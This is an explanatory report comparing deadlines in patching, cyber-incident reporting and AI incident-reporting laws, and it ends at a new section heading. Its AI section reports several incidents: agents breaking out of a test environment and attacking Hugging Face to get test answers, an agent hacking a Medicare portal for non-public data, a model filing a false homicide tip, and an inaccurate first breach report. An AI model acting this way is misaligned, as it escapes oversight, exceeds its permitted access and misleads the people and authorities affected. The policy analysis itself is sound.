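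The payment-card industry has kept its patch deadline the longest. Shops and payment companies that handle card data must follow PCI DSS, a security standard that the major card companies impose through contracts. Its first edition, in 2004, gave them one month from release to install relevant security patches. Version 4.0 (2022) applied that deadline to patches for critical and high-severity flaws, and version 4.0.1 (June 2024) narrowed it to critical flaws. Each company ranks the flaws itself, so it has some influence over which patches the deadline covers.

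CIP-007 applies to computers that help run the North American power grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) drafts the standard, the industry votes on it, and in the United States a federal energy regulator must approve it. Under version 6, which took effect in 2016, a power company must check for new patches and assess them at least every 35 days. It then has another 35 days to install each relevant patch or write a dated plan for reducing the risk. A patch released the day after one assessment can therefore wait about 70 days before the company must install it or write a plan. If the company chooses a plan, it sets the completion date itself.

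| Rule | Clock start | Deadline for serious flaws | Legal force | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Essentials | Release of the update | 14 days | Condition of a voluntary certificate | Version 3.3, April 2026 (deadline unchanged) |
| CERT-In blueprint | Not stated | 12 hours to 5 days | Guidance | Version 1.0, May 2026 |
| Essential Eight | Release of the patch | 48 hours or two weeks for internet-facing services | Binding on federal departments, mostly advice for others | November 2023 |
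| PCI DSS | Release of the patch | One month | Contract | Version 4.0.1, June 2024 |
| CIP-007 | Previous assessment, then the new one | 35 days to assess, 35 more to patch or plan | Law, with fines | Version 6, in force from 2016 |

Suppose a vendor releases a patch at nine on a Monday morning for a critical flaw that attackers are already using against internet-facing machines. If the deadlines run from release, an Indian company following the blueprint acts by nine that evening and an Australian department by Wednesday morning. A British firm with a certificate has until the Monday two weeks later, and a shop that takes card payments has a month, by which time a power company may not yet have assessed the patch.

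The shortest deadline in the table has the weakest penalty. An Indian company that misses the 12-hour deadline breaks no rule, while US regulators can fine a power company more than a million dollars a day for each violation. A regulator that punishes lateness needs a deadline that nearly everyone can meet, so binding deadlines tend to be set to suit the slowest organisations they cover. Penalties only partly explain the differences between deadlines, because some of these machines are also harder to patch.

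### When a fast patch does harm

Patches sometimes break working systems. In May 2022 Microsoft released an update that fixed, among other things, a Windows flaw that attackers were already using. CISA put the flaw in its KEV catalogue. The same update caused some logins to fail on domain controllers, the servers that check users' logins. CISA took the flaw off the list within days and restored it on 1 July, with instructions for avoiding the problem. For seven weeks, agencies had no catalogue deadline for a flaw in active use, because installing the update could have locked out their own staff.

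The usual precaution is to install an update on a few machines first and watch them before updating the rest. Qualys lists such phased rollouts in its summary of the NCSC's guidance, under which organisations should test updates without delaying them. A two-week deadline leaves time for several phases, but a twelve-hour deadline barely allows one, particularly if a fault appears only when staff log in the next morning.

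Patching is riskier in industrial plants because restarting a computer can stop physical equipment. In March 2008 an engineer installed a software update on a computer in the business network of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. According to the Washington Post, the restart reset data on the plant's control system, and the safety systems treated the missing data as a drop in cooling water. They shut the reactor down for 48 hours. The safety systems worked as designed and nobody was in danger, but few plant operators would risk an unplanned shutdown every time a vendor releases a patch. Many wait to install patches until a planned shutdown, which may be months away.

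A new release can also be malicious. Developers build much of their software from free packages in public registries, and their tools often fetch new versions automatically. Attackers tricked one developer into giving up his login and, on 8 September 2025, published altered versions of 18 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript. Together, the packages were downloaded more than two billion times a week. Other developers noticed, and the altered versions were gone within about two hours, so anyone who had waited a day before updating would have avoided them.

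That month pnpm, a tool for installing such packages, added a setting that blocks new versions until they reach an age the user chooses. Waiting seven days leaves time to meet Cyber Essentials' 14-day deadline but misses every deadline in CERT-In's blueprint. One way to avoid this conflict is to exempt security fixes from the wait. GitHub's automatic updater, Dependabot, can delay ordinary new versions for a set number of days but does not delay fixes for known vulnerabilities.

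Waiting works only if somebody finds the malicious code in the meantime. In February 2024 an attacker who had spent years gaining the trust of the people behind XZ Utils, a compression tool common on Linux, released a version with a hidden back door. A Microsoft engineer discovered it 34 days later while investigating why logins had become slightly slow. Waiting a week would not have helped, and a firm that installed the update on day 14 would have had the back door for almost three weeks before it was discovered.

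### Mitigation in place of a patch

Much of this conflict goes away if the deadline is for reducing the danger rather than installing the patch. Within hours, an organisation can often disconnect a vulnerable machine from the internet, restrict who can reach it or switch off the faulty feature. None of these steps requires new code from a vendor, and staff can reverse them if something goes wrong.

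CERT-In's 12-hour target is less extreme than it looks because an organisation can meet it by patching, mitigating or removing the exposure. Where no patch exists, CERT-In recommends isolation, access restrictions or extra monitoring until one is available. ASD gives similar advice for updates that have to be delayed.

Cyber Essentials is stricter on this point, despite its longer deadline. The NCSC counts configuration changes and scripts as fixes only if the vendor has approved them, so a firewall rule that the firm devised itself does not satisfy the 14-day deadline. This makes the assessor's work easier, since judging whether a firm's own measure really blocks an attack takes more skill than checking a version number. It also means a firm with a fragile system may have to install a patch it has good reason to distrust.

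If a rule accepts mitigation in place of a patch, the temporary measure may become permanent. Under CIP-007, a senior manager at the power company can approve an extension to the company's own plan, so the 35 days limit how long it can take to decide but not how long the flaw stays in place. Two deadlines would work better than one. The first would give an organisation hours to cut off the attacker's route, and the second would give it weeks, or until the next planned shutdown, to install a tested patch. Some systems can't be isolated without causing the outage that the organisation hoped to avoid by delaying the patch. For example, a gateway that employees use to work from home has to be connected to the internet.

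## Deadlines for reporting cyber incidents and data breaches

Deadlines for reporting a cyber incident or data breach range from one hour in China to four business days under US securities rules. They also start from different events, so two rules with the same time limit can require reports days apart.

### The main deadlines and their clock starts

The GDPR covers any breach of personal data, whether an attacker steals a customer file or an employee emails it to the wrong person. NIS2, an EU directive on the security of sectors such as energy, transport and health, covers significant incidents even if they involve no personal data. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has given makers of software and connected devices 24 hours to report that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products.

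In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to tell investors about serious incidents. A separate law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), will require reports to CISA once the agency finishes the rule that puts the law into effect.

| Rule | Clock start | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The organisation becomes aware of a personal data breach | 72 hours | Data protection authority |
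| NIS2 | The organisation becomes aware of a significant incident | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller notification, then one month for a final report | National cyber authority or response team |
| Cyber Resilience Act | The manufacturer becomes aware that attackers are exploiting a flaw | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for details; final report 14 days after a fix is available | National response team and the EU's cyber agency |
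| India's 2022 direction | The organisation notices the incident or hears of it | 6 hours | CERT-In |
| China's 2025 measures | The operator finds or hears of a serious incident | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators | Sector regulator and police, or provincial internet regulator |
| SEC rules | The company determines that the incident is material | 4 business days | Investors, through a public filing |
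| CIRCIA (not yet in force) | The organisation reasonably believes an incident has occurred, or pays a ransom | 72 hours, or 24 hours after a ransom payment | CISA |

One attack can trigger several of these deadlines. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists six EU reporting regimes that the Digital Omnibus, the package containing the 96-hour proposal, would affect.

### Where 72 hours came from

In its 2012 proposal for the GDPR, the European Commission set a 24-hour deadline for reporting data breaches. In 2014 the European Parliament preferred "without undue delay", with a presumption in the preamble that this meant 72 hours at most. National governments, negotiating in the Council, moved the 72 hours into the article in 2015 but limited the duty to high-risk breaches. The final law of 2016 kept the 72-hour deadline and widened the duty to every breach except those unlikely to put anyone at risk.

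The GDPR's preamble explains how delay can hurt people, for example through fraud or identity theft, but it gives no reason for setting the deadline at 72 hours rather than two days or five. It doesn't connect the deadline to how long companies need to investigate or how soon authorities can act. The deadline looks like a compromise between institutions that wanted different things.

The US Department of Defense had applied the same 72-hour reporting deadline to some contractors since 2013. When Congress debated CIRCIA in 2021, one Senate bill proposed 24 hours and another proposed 72. The EU chose 72 hours again for the main notification in NIS2, whose 2016 predecessor set no numeric deadline.

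Drafters have a sensible reason to copy a deadline even if nobody has tested it, since a company bound by several laws can then follow one timetable. But each copy makes the deadline harder to change, because revising one law puts it out of step with the others.

### One ransomware attack under three rules

Suppose CIRCIA's final rule is in force and applies to an electricity company that operates in Europe and the United States and is listed in New York. At eight on a Monday morning, the company's engineers find their computers encrypted and a ransom note. The attackers broke in two weeks earlier.

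Under CIRCIA, the 72-hour reporting period starts when a company "reasonably believes" that a reportable incident has occurred. CISA wrote in its 2024 proposal that any preliminary check should take hours, not days. If a company's engineers know by noon on Monday that an attack has shut down important systems, the report is due by noon on Thursday. If the company pays a ransom at six on Friday evening, it must report the payment by six on Saturday evening.

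The GDPR's 72 hours start when the company becomes "aware" of a breach of personal data. Under European regulators' guidelines, a company is aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised such data. The encrypted computers held only engineering files, but at four on Wednesday afternoon investigators discover that the attackers also copied a customer database, so the report is due at four on Saturday afternoon. If the encrypted computers had held customer records, the company would have been aware by noon on Monday, because losing access to personal data also counts as a breach.

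The SEC's deadline of four business days starts when the company "determines" that the incident is material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must decide "without unreasonable delay", but the SEC set no fixed number of days for this. The executives wait for a cost estimate and decide on Wednesday of the second week.

| Rule | Clock start | Report due | Days since the break-in |
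|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA | Monday, noon | Thursday, noon | 17 |
| GDPR | Wednesday, 4 p.m. | Saturday, 4 p.m. | 19 |
| SEC | Wednesday of the second week | Tuesday of the third week | 29 |

CIRCIA and the GDPR both allow 72 hours for reporting, but these two reports are due 52 hours apart because the 72-hour periods start at different times. Extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours would add 24 hours, less than half of that gap.

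A company has the most control over its reporting deadline when the deadline runs from the date the company "determines" that an incident is material. In November 2023 a ransomware gang called AlphV complained to the SEC that one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to disclose the attack within four days. The gang had misread the rule, which was not yet in effect and would have counted from when MeridianLink decided whether the attack was material, not from the break-in.

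The EU tried to limit this freedom for banks and other financial firms. Under rules made for its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a bank must report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. But a bank that recognises only on the third day that an incident is major gets four hours from that point, even though the 24 hours have passed.

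### CIRCIA fixed the numbers and left the scope open

When Congress passed CIRCIA in March 2022, it wrote both deadlines into the statute and barred CISA from requiring incident reports earlier than 72 hours. It left CISA to decide which organisations must report and which incidents count.

Those decisions have taken far longer than Congress allowed. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024 that would cover organisations in 16 sectors, from hospitals to defence contractors. Frank Balonis of the security company Kiteworks put the total at about 316,000 (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*). About 72,000 of them are defence contractors and subcontractors that already report incidents to the Department of Defense. Many commenters asked CISA to cover fewer organisations, reduce the burden and match other federal reporting rules more closely.

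CISA missed its statutory deadline of October 2025 for the final rule, then missed a target of May 2026. In July the government set a new target of September. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the rule reached the White House for review on 1 October and was still pending on 10 November. The executive order governing these reviews normally allows 90 days, which would end on 30 December.

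The White House has often cleared draft final rules within a few weeks, according to Wiley Rein's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. The firm also noted that the text was not public, so nobody outside government could tell how far CISA had changed it.

More than four and a half years after Congress chose 72 hours, no company has had to meet that deadline. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA. Congress settled the number quickly, and the delay came from the harder question of scope, which it delegated.

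This division of power also means that CISA can amend the rule if it covers too many small companies, but will have to ask Congress for a new law if 72 hours proves too slow. By contrast, CISA could cut the federal patch deadline to three days by itself.

### The proposal to move from 72 hours to 96

The EU's proposal would give organisations an extra day to notify the authority and require them to report only breaches likely to put people at high risk.

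The second change matters more. At present an organisation must report a breach unless it is unlikely to create any risk, so a company in doubt should report. Under the proposal, a company that is unsure whether the risk is high could decide not to report. Companies would make this judgement in the first days after an attack, when they know least about what the attackers took.

In its May negotiating text, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Council of the EU argues that raising the threshold would reduce the burden on organisations and match the test that already decides when they must tell the people affected. Organisations would still have to document every breach, so a regulator could examine the smaller ones later, but without a notification it would often have no reason to look.

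The authorities that would receive fewer reports support both changes. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, gave their opinion in February 2026. In the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, they expected the changes to reduce paperwork significantly without any loss of protection for individuals. They strongly opposed another part of the same package, its new definition of personal data.

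Hickman, quoted by the law firm White & Case (2026), welcomed the extra day but expected it to make "very little difference" to most companies. Early reports have to be vague because investigations take time, and companies will still send the details later. If that is right, the extra day would save companies little work, and most of the savings would come from reporting fewer breaches.

In Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), Josep Jover raised a concern about the package as a whole, warning against confusing less bureaucracy with weaker guarantees. His criticism fits the high-risk threshold better than the 96-hour deadline, because a regulator can still investigate a breach it hears about on the fourth day but probably won't investigate one it never hears about.

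A June draft of the Council's position, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would also have the EDPB draw up lists of circumstances that do and do not create a high risk. The EDPB would have to review the lists at least every three years, and the Commission could adopt updates without new legislation. But the 96-hour deadline would remain in the article itself, so changing it again would take another amendment.

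Progress has been slow, for reasons that have little to do with the deadline. National governments failed to agree on the package on 7 October 2026 but did so two weeks later, after adding the trade secret protection Germany wanted (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). They had also disagreed about cookies and reporting portals. The Commission wanted a single EU portal where a company could report once to every authority. Six governments, including Germany and France, called that inadequate because the underlying reporting rules would still differ (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)*, 2026). The Council's agreed position instead has a portal in each country and an EU information point (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026).

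Parliament's negotiators presented a first draft in July (Tar, 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*). Members have since submitted more than 1,000 amendments. In late October, Parliament still had no date for a vote on its position. EU leaders had asked for agreement by the end of 2026, which now looks unlikely. Until a new law takes effect, the deadline remains 72 hours.

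If the final law keeps the 72-hour deadline in NIS2, an energy company that loses customer data in a serious attack will have to notify its cyber authority within 72 hours and its data protection authority within 96. Both deadlines are now 72 hours.

### Why faster attacks need not mean faster reports

Authorities use incident reports for three purposes, and each needs a different speed.

*Helping the victim* is urgent because an authority's advice on containing an attack or recovering data is most useful in the first hours. Someone at the authority must also be free to give it. NIS2 therefore sets a target for the authority as well, which is to respond within 24 hours of an early warning where possible.

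*Warning others* is urgent if attackers are using the same technique elsewhere. One manufacturer's report about an exploited flaw can protect everyone who uses the product, which is a good reason for the 24-hour deadline in the Cyber Resilience Act. CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities also depends on someone reporting attacks to the agency.

*Supervising the organisation* can wait, because a regulator deciding whether a company protected its customers' data needs an accurate account more than an early one, and the decision may take months anyway.

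Faster attacks strengthen the case for quick help and warnings but hardly affect supervision. Data protection authorities mainly supervise, so the EU can reasonably give companies longer to report to them than the one day it allows for early warnings to cyber authorities. But people whose data an attacker has stolen need to hear quickly, so that they can change passwords or watch their bank accounts. The GDPR separately requires organisations to tell them "without undue delay" when the risk is high.

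Reporting deadlines can do little about the fastest attacks. Many criminal groups specialise. One group breaks in and hands the access to another, which steals data or installs ransomware. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time between the break-in and the hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

No report can arrive within 22 seconds, so India's six-hour deadline is now too slow to interrupt a typical hand-over. When it was introduced in 2022, it was just short enough to have helped in a typical case, provided that the victim noticed the break-in at once. A 72-hour deadline was already far too slow in 2022, so faster hand-overs have not made it any less useful for this purpose.

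The 22-second figure also overstates how much faster attackers have become. Mandiant attributes the drop to groups that install their partners' tools during the break-in, which makes the hand-over almost automatic. The figure does not mean that ransomware starts running 22 seconds later. Mandiant advises companies to treat minor malware alerts as signs of a bigger attack, which concerns their own monitoring rather than what they report to an authority.

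Detection is much slower. In 2025 attackers were inside a network for a median of 14 days before anyone noticed, up from 11 the year before. In espionage cases, and in cases of North Koreans who had taken jobs as remote IT workers, the median was 122 days.

If the deadline starts when a company detects an intruder and the company uses the full 72 hours, the median report arrives 17 days after the break-in. With a 96-hour deadline it would arrive after 18 days, and with India's six-hour deadline after a little over 14. In a typical espionage case, cutting the deadline from 72 hours to six would bring the report forward from day 125 to day 122. Halving the time to detection would save more time than changing the deadline, bringing the report forward by seven days in the median case and 61 days in the espionage case.

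Quick reports can still help other victims detect intrusions sooner. Organisations found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52% of Mandiant's investigations, up from 43% in 2024. In the other 48%, they learned of it from outside, sometimes from the attackers' ransom note. Companies can learn what to look for from a warning based on another company's report, which is the strongest argument for keeping some reporting deadlines short.

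### Reporting in stages

Staged reporting requires a little information early and more later, so that authorities get a quick warning and victims don't have to guess. The EU tried it in 2013 with telecom companies, which had 24 hours to report a personal data breach and could send missing details within another three days. NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act now use the same approach.

A short first report also takes less of the victim's time. The people who know most about an attack are usually the ones trying to stop it, and filling out a form takes them away from that work. If the form requires only what they already know, a 24-hour deadline is manageable even for a company in serious trouble.

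An early warning may contain too little to help anyone. Under NIS2, the 24-hour warning has to indicate whether the organisation suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. Technical traces of the attack, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, are due with the 72-hour notification, if the victim has them. Other companies need these traces to search their own networks, but they may wait three days for them even if the victim had them within hours. Lawmakers could fix this by asking for the early warning to include any traces the victim has already found, without requiring the victim to look for more.

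Authorities must also be able to combine the reports. On 9 November 2026 CISA introduced a new form on which organisations describe attackers' behaviour in the terms of ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques. CISA expects this to help it recognise when separate incidents are part of one campaign. The form is still voluntary for all organisations except federal civilian agencies.

A later deadline for the final report doesn't help a company that has already deleted the logs it needs. Mandiant found that some spies using a back door called BRICKSTORM had stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, while many organisations delete their logs after 90. A company that discovers such an intruder can spend a month on its final report and still be unable to say how the intruder got in. CISA's proposed CIRCIA rule would make organisations keep records of a reported incident for two years,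 but it wouldn't recover logs deleted before the discovery.

Staged reporting makes deadlines easier to revise, because lawmakers can change one without changing the others. If attackers start reusing a technique against new victims within hours, the EU could cut the deadline for the first warning from 24 hours to six and leave the 72-hour and one-month reports unchanged. The GDPR also lets organisations supply details in phases, but it sets a numeric deadline only for the first notification, so extending that deadline from 72 hours to 96 gives companies another day before they have to tell the data protection authority anything.

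## Incident deadlines and start dates in AI laws

Most cybersecurity rules require the victim of an attack to report it, but AI laws put that duty on the company that developed the AI, which may be the only one that knows what its model did.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a medical device. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, covers the most capable general-purpose models.

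| Rule | Clock start | Deadline | Who can change the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's legislature |
| RAISE Act | The developer learns of the incident | 72 hours | New York's legislature |
| AI Act, Article 73 | The provider, or sometimes the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | European Parliament and Council |
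| EU code of practice | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | A revision of the code, without new legislation |

### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires reports of four kinds of "critical safety incident":

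- Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
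- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Under California's definition, a developer would not have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody was hurt, whereas the EU code would give it five days to report the same theft. Legislators narrowed California's definition late in the process. A California Assembly committee analysis of September 2025 lists amendments that limited some categories to incidents that result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

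*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have since adopted the same definition. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may have to know whether its model was deceptive, or whether catastrophic risk has risen, before it can tell whether it must report an incident. Governments want incident reports because they cannot yet answer these questions.

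The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader. It includes serious harm to one person's health, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. All of these require harm or a breach of the law, so a near miss doesn't count.

### Who can change the deadlines

All three laws set their deadlines in the legislation itself. SB 53 provides for regular advice on updating the law, but only on which models and companies it covers. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025) describes the Department of Technology's job as helping legislators refine the scope as technology advances. No one has a similar duty to reconsider the 15-day deadline.

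New York gave its regulator more power. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the act. An agency normally can't use rulemaking authority to override a number in a statute, but Davis Polk notes that this office may approve federal laws or guidance as alternative standards for incident reporting. If the federal government set a 24-hour deadline and the office approved it, New York could accept reports on that timetable without a vote by the state legislature. California's emergency services office has a similar power.

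The European Commission can use delegated powers to change some parts of the AI Act, but not Article 73. The code is easier to revise, because the act requires the Commission's AI Office to encourage updates. Its five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches could be cut to two days without going through Parliament, although companies would have to accept the new version.

### Where the figures came from

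The EU took the AI Act's deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days from its rules for medical devices. Article 87 of the 2017 Medical Device Regulation gives manufacturers 2 days to report a serious public health threat, 10 days to report a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and 15 days to report other serious incidents. Article 73 of the AI Act uses very similar wording. The Commission's 2021 draft of the Act had only the 15-day deadline, and Parliament wanted 72 hours for every serious incident, but the final law has all three deadlines from the medical rules.

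Those deadlines suit a product like an infusion pump, which the manufacturer may need to get back from a hospital and take apart before it can say whether the pump caused the injury. With an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own), the developer often has a record of every step, so finding the cause may take less time. An agent's mistakes can also multiply faster. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local.

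The 72-hour deadline, already common in cyber rules, came to New York through California's SB 1047, an AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 repeated SB 1047's wording on when the clock starts almost exactly. A developer had to report within 72 hours of learning of an incident, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced in December that she had signed the bill, her office described the 72 hours as running from "determining" that an incident had occurred. A developer can delay a determination more easily than it can deny having known the facts, as the SEC's rule for listed companies shows.

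California's 15-day deadline is harder to trace. It matches the EU's general deadline, and US drug companies also have 15 days to report serious and unexpected side effects. In SB 53's opening findings, the legislature calls "timely" reporting essential but does not explain why 15 days is timely.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental agent without the usual safeguards to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The agent had trouble finding the figures, and early on 19 June it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

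OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. On 10 September, 29 days later, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it was sent.

OpenAI found the breach only by reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs, which the company says it began doing after the Hugging Face attack (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*). Hugging Face had detected that attack itself and disclosed it five days before OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. If the agents had attacked a less watchful target in July, Australia might have waited much longer to learn of the breach.

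The first report was also wrong on one point. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI told Services Australia that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. OpenAI's public apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, as Gibson reports. An agency needs to know quickly if credentials were accessed so that it can replace the passwords or keys. SB 53 lets developers amend a report when they learn more, but does not require them to.

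### The Philadelphia tip

On 18 July Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On one page, part of a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam in the site's records and that nobody had forwarded it to the police, who learned of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October.

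*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it. The discovery therefore came after 18 September, less than 19 days before Anthropic told the police. Anthropic may have taken anywhere from a day or two to more than two weeks to report it.

### Which laws applied

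Probably none of the four sets of rules required a report of either event. New York's law was not yet in force. Neither event caused a death or an injury, which rules out three of California's four categories. The fourth requires a model to deceive its own developer, whereas Claude's tip could have misled the police. Haiku, the smallest of Anthropic's main models, also may not have used enough training compute for SB 53 to cover it.

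California's view that the Hugging Face attack was not reportable under SB 53 makes it even less likely that the Medicare breach was. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, of the state's emergency services office, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Arnold and Llerena were less certain. They thought the attack might satisfy parts of the fourth category, but that a materially increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest part to show. Snow's office receives the reports, and since it did not require one for Hugging Face, it is unlikely to require one for a breach that involved a single portal and no patient records.

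The EU's rules fit these cases no better. A research agent with no high-risk use falls outside Article 73, and the AI Act largely exempts testing before a model goes on the market. The code covers cyberattacks, but OpenAI never intended to release the model that broke into the portal. Claude Haiku was on the market, but the tip went to a spam folder and did no serious harm.

Australia has breach-notification laws, but they mainly bind organisations that hold personal data or run critical infrastructure. They do little when the victim hasn't noticed the breach and the foreign company whose software broke in has all the evidence. The government plans to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.

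Even if SB 53 had applied, OpenAI could have met the 15-day deadline by reporting to California's emergency services office. The law does not require a developer to tell the victim, so Services Australia might have learned nothing from the report.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) also conclude that California must ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Arnold and Llerena would widen the definition of an incident and relax the deadline for most events, keeping fast reports for the few that need an urgent response. That seems the better trade-off, because a short deadline doesn't help with incidents the law doesn't cover.

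### What a deadline from discovery leaves out

Suppose both events had been reportable and the law had required the developer to tell the affected authority. The table counts days from the model's action.

| | Medicare breach | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| Developer discovered it | Day 54 at the latest | After day 62 |
| Report due under a 72-hour deadline | Day 57 at the latest | After day 65 |
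| Report due under a 15-day deadline | Day 69 at the latest | After day 77 |
| Developer actually told the authority | Day 83 | Day 81 |

A 72-hour deadline would have brought the Medicare report forward by at least 26 days, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach. In the Philadelphia case, the police would have remained uninformed for more than two months even with a duty to report immediately on discovery.

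A deadline that starts at discovery also rewards a developer for not looking for incidents, much as a patch deadline that starts at detection rewards an agency for rarely scanning its systems. This problem is easier to solve for AI developers than for victims of ordinary hackers, because a developer can keep complete logs of its own agents' actions, while hackers delete their traces and hide in other people's networks.

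Lawmakers could therefore also set a deadline for checking. If OpenAI had been required to review each run's internet activity within 14 days and report what it found within another three, Services Australia would have heard by 6 July. People could not have read all the billions of runs that OpenAI's retrospective review covered, so the duty would depend on automated checks, which miss things. A developer might also claim that it had checked and seen nothing, but a regulator could at least ask for evidence of the check. It cannot do that when the law applies only after the developer discovers an incident.

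SB 53 already has one scheduled reporting duty. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. This covers models the public never sees, including experimental ones like OpenAI's. But the duty applies to assessments rather than incidents, so a company that does little assessment will not have much to report.

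### The EU's moving start date

A law's start date is also fixed in advance, and it can turn out to be too early if preparations take longer than lawmakers expected. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, credit and education, and a year later for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts and medical devices.

Many of these duties are broad. For example, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The EU relies on technical standards, written by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, to turn such words into tests that an engineer can run. Companies don't have to follow the standards, but one that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers. The Commission asked for the standards by April 2025, but the two bodies missed that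 date. By late 2025 they were aiming for the end of 2026, after the first of these duties were due to start.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed tying the start date to its own decision that adequate support was available, in the form of technical standards, common specifications or guidelines. The duties would begin six months after that decision for uses such as hiring, and 12 months after it for products. If the decision came too late or never came, they would begin on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

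If the Commission had declared the support adequate on 1 October 2026, for instance, the duties for hiring software would have started on 1 April 2027 and those for medical devices on 1 October 2027. A decision in September 2027 would not have affected either start date, because both final dates would have come first.

In 2026, the Council and Parliament both replaced this mechanism with fixed dates, mainly for legal certainty. Under the mechanism, a company selling hiring software would have known only that its duties might begin at any time up to December 2027, with perhaps six months' warning. It might need longer to collect test data, write the documentation and change its product. The Commission would also have had to judge what "adequate" meant, and companies that disagreed could have challenged its decision.

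Another objection to a floating date is that companies help write the technical standards and might delay them to postpone the law. The Commission's final dates limited how much companies could gain by delaying. Fixed dates remove this incentive entirely, but they also mean that the protections no longer start sooner if the standards are finished early.

To make the start dates certain, the legislators chose the latest ones that the Commission's proposal allowed. The duties begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, a delay of 16 months, and on 2 August 2028 for products, a delay of 12 months. If the technical standards are late again, the EU will have to let the duties begin without them or pass another amendment.

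The postponement also affects incident reports. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the EU also postponed the rules that define those systems. The 2-, 10- and 15-day deadlines will therefore apply to few systems before December 2027.

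## Training-compute thresholds in AI laws

California's 15-day reporting deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline apply only to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. The deadlines in the EU code of practice apply to models with systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Both thresholds date from 2023.

### Counting the operations

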